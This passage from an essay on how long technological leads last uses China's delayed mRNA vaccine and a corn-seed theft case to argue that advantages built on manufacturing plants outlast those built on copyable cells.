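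Covid vaccines show how long a new method can take to spread even after it is known to work. American regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccine in December 2020. China had an older type of vaccine by the end of that month, but didn't authorise its own messenger RNA vaccine until March 2023, 27 months after the American one. Although the virus's genetic sequence was public throughout, Chinese companies still had to learn how to wrap the fragile molecule in droplets of fat and make the vaccine in quantity, then test it on thousands of people. The older vaccines worked less well, but China could use them in the meantime.

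Biotechnology would come closest to the breakthrough in question if engineers could make cells produce almost anything. The cells themselves would be easy to copy. With enough food and room, a single bacterium that doubled every hour would become ten tonnes of bacteria in under three days. A thief would also need to take very little. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Mo Hailong, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal valuable corn seeds, some of which his associates had dug up from fields in Iowa. Anyone with a few such seeds can grow more, so a lead that depended on the cells alone would be hard to protect. But companies would still need sugar, steel tanks and equipment to purify the product. A lead in tanks and purification plants would last longer, because a rival would have to build its own, and a large plant takes years to build.
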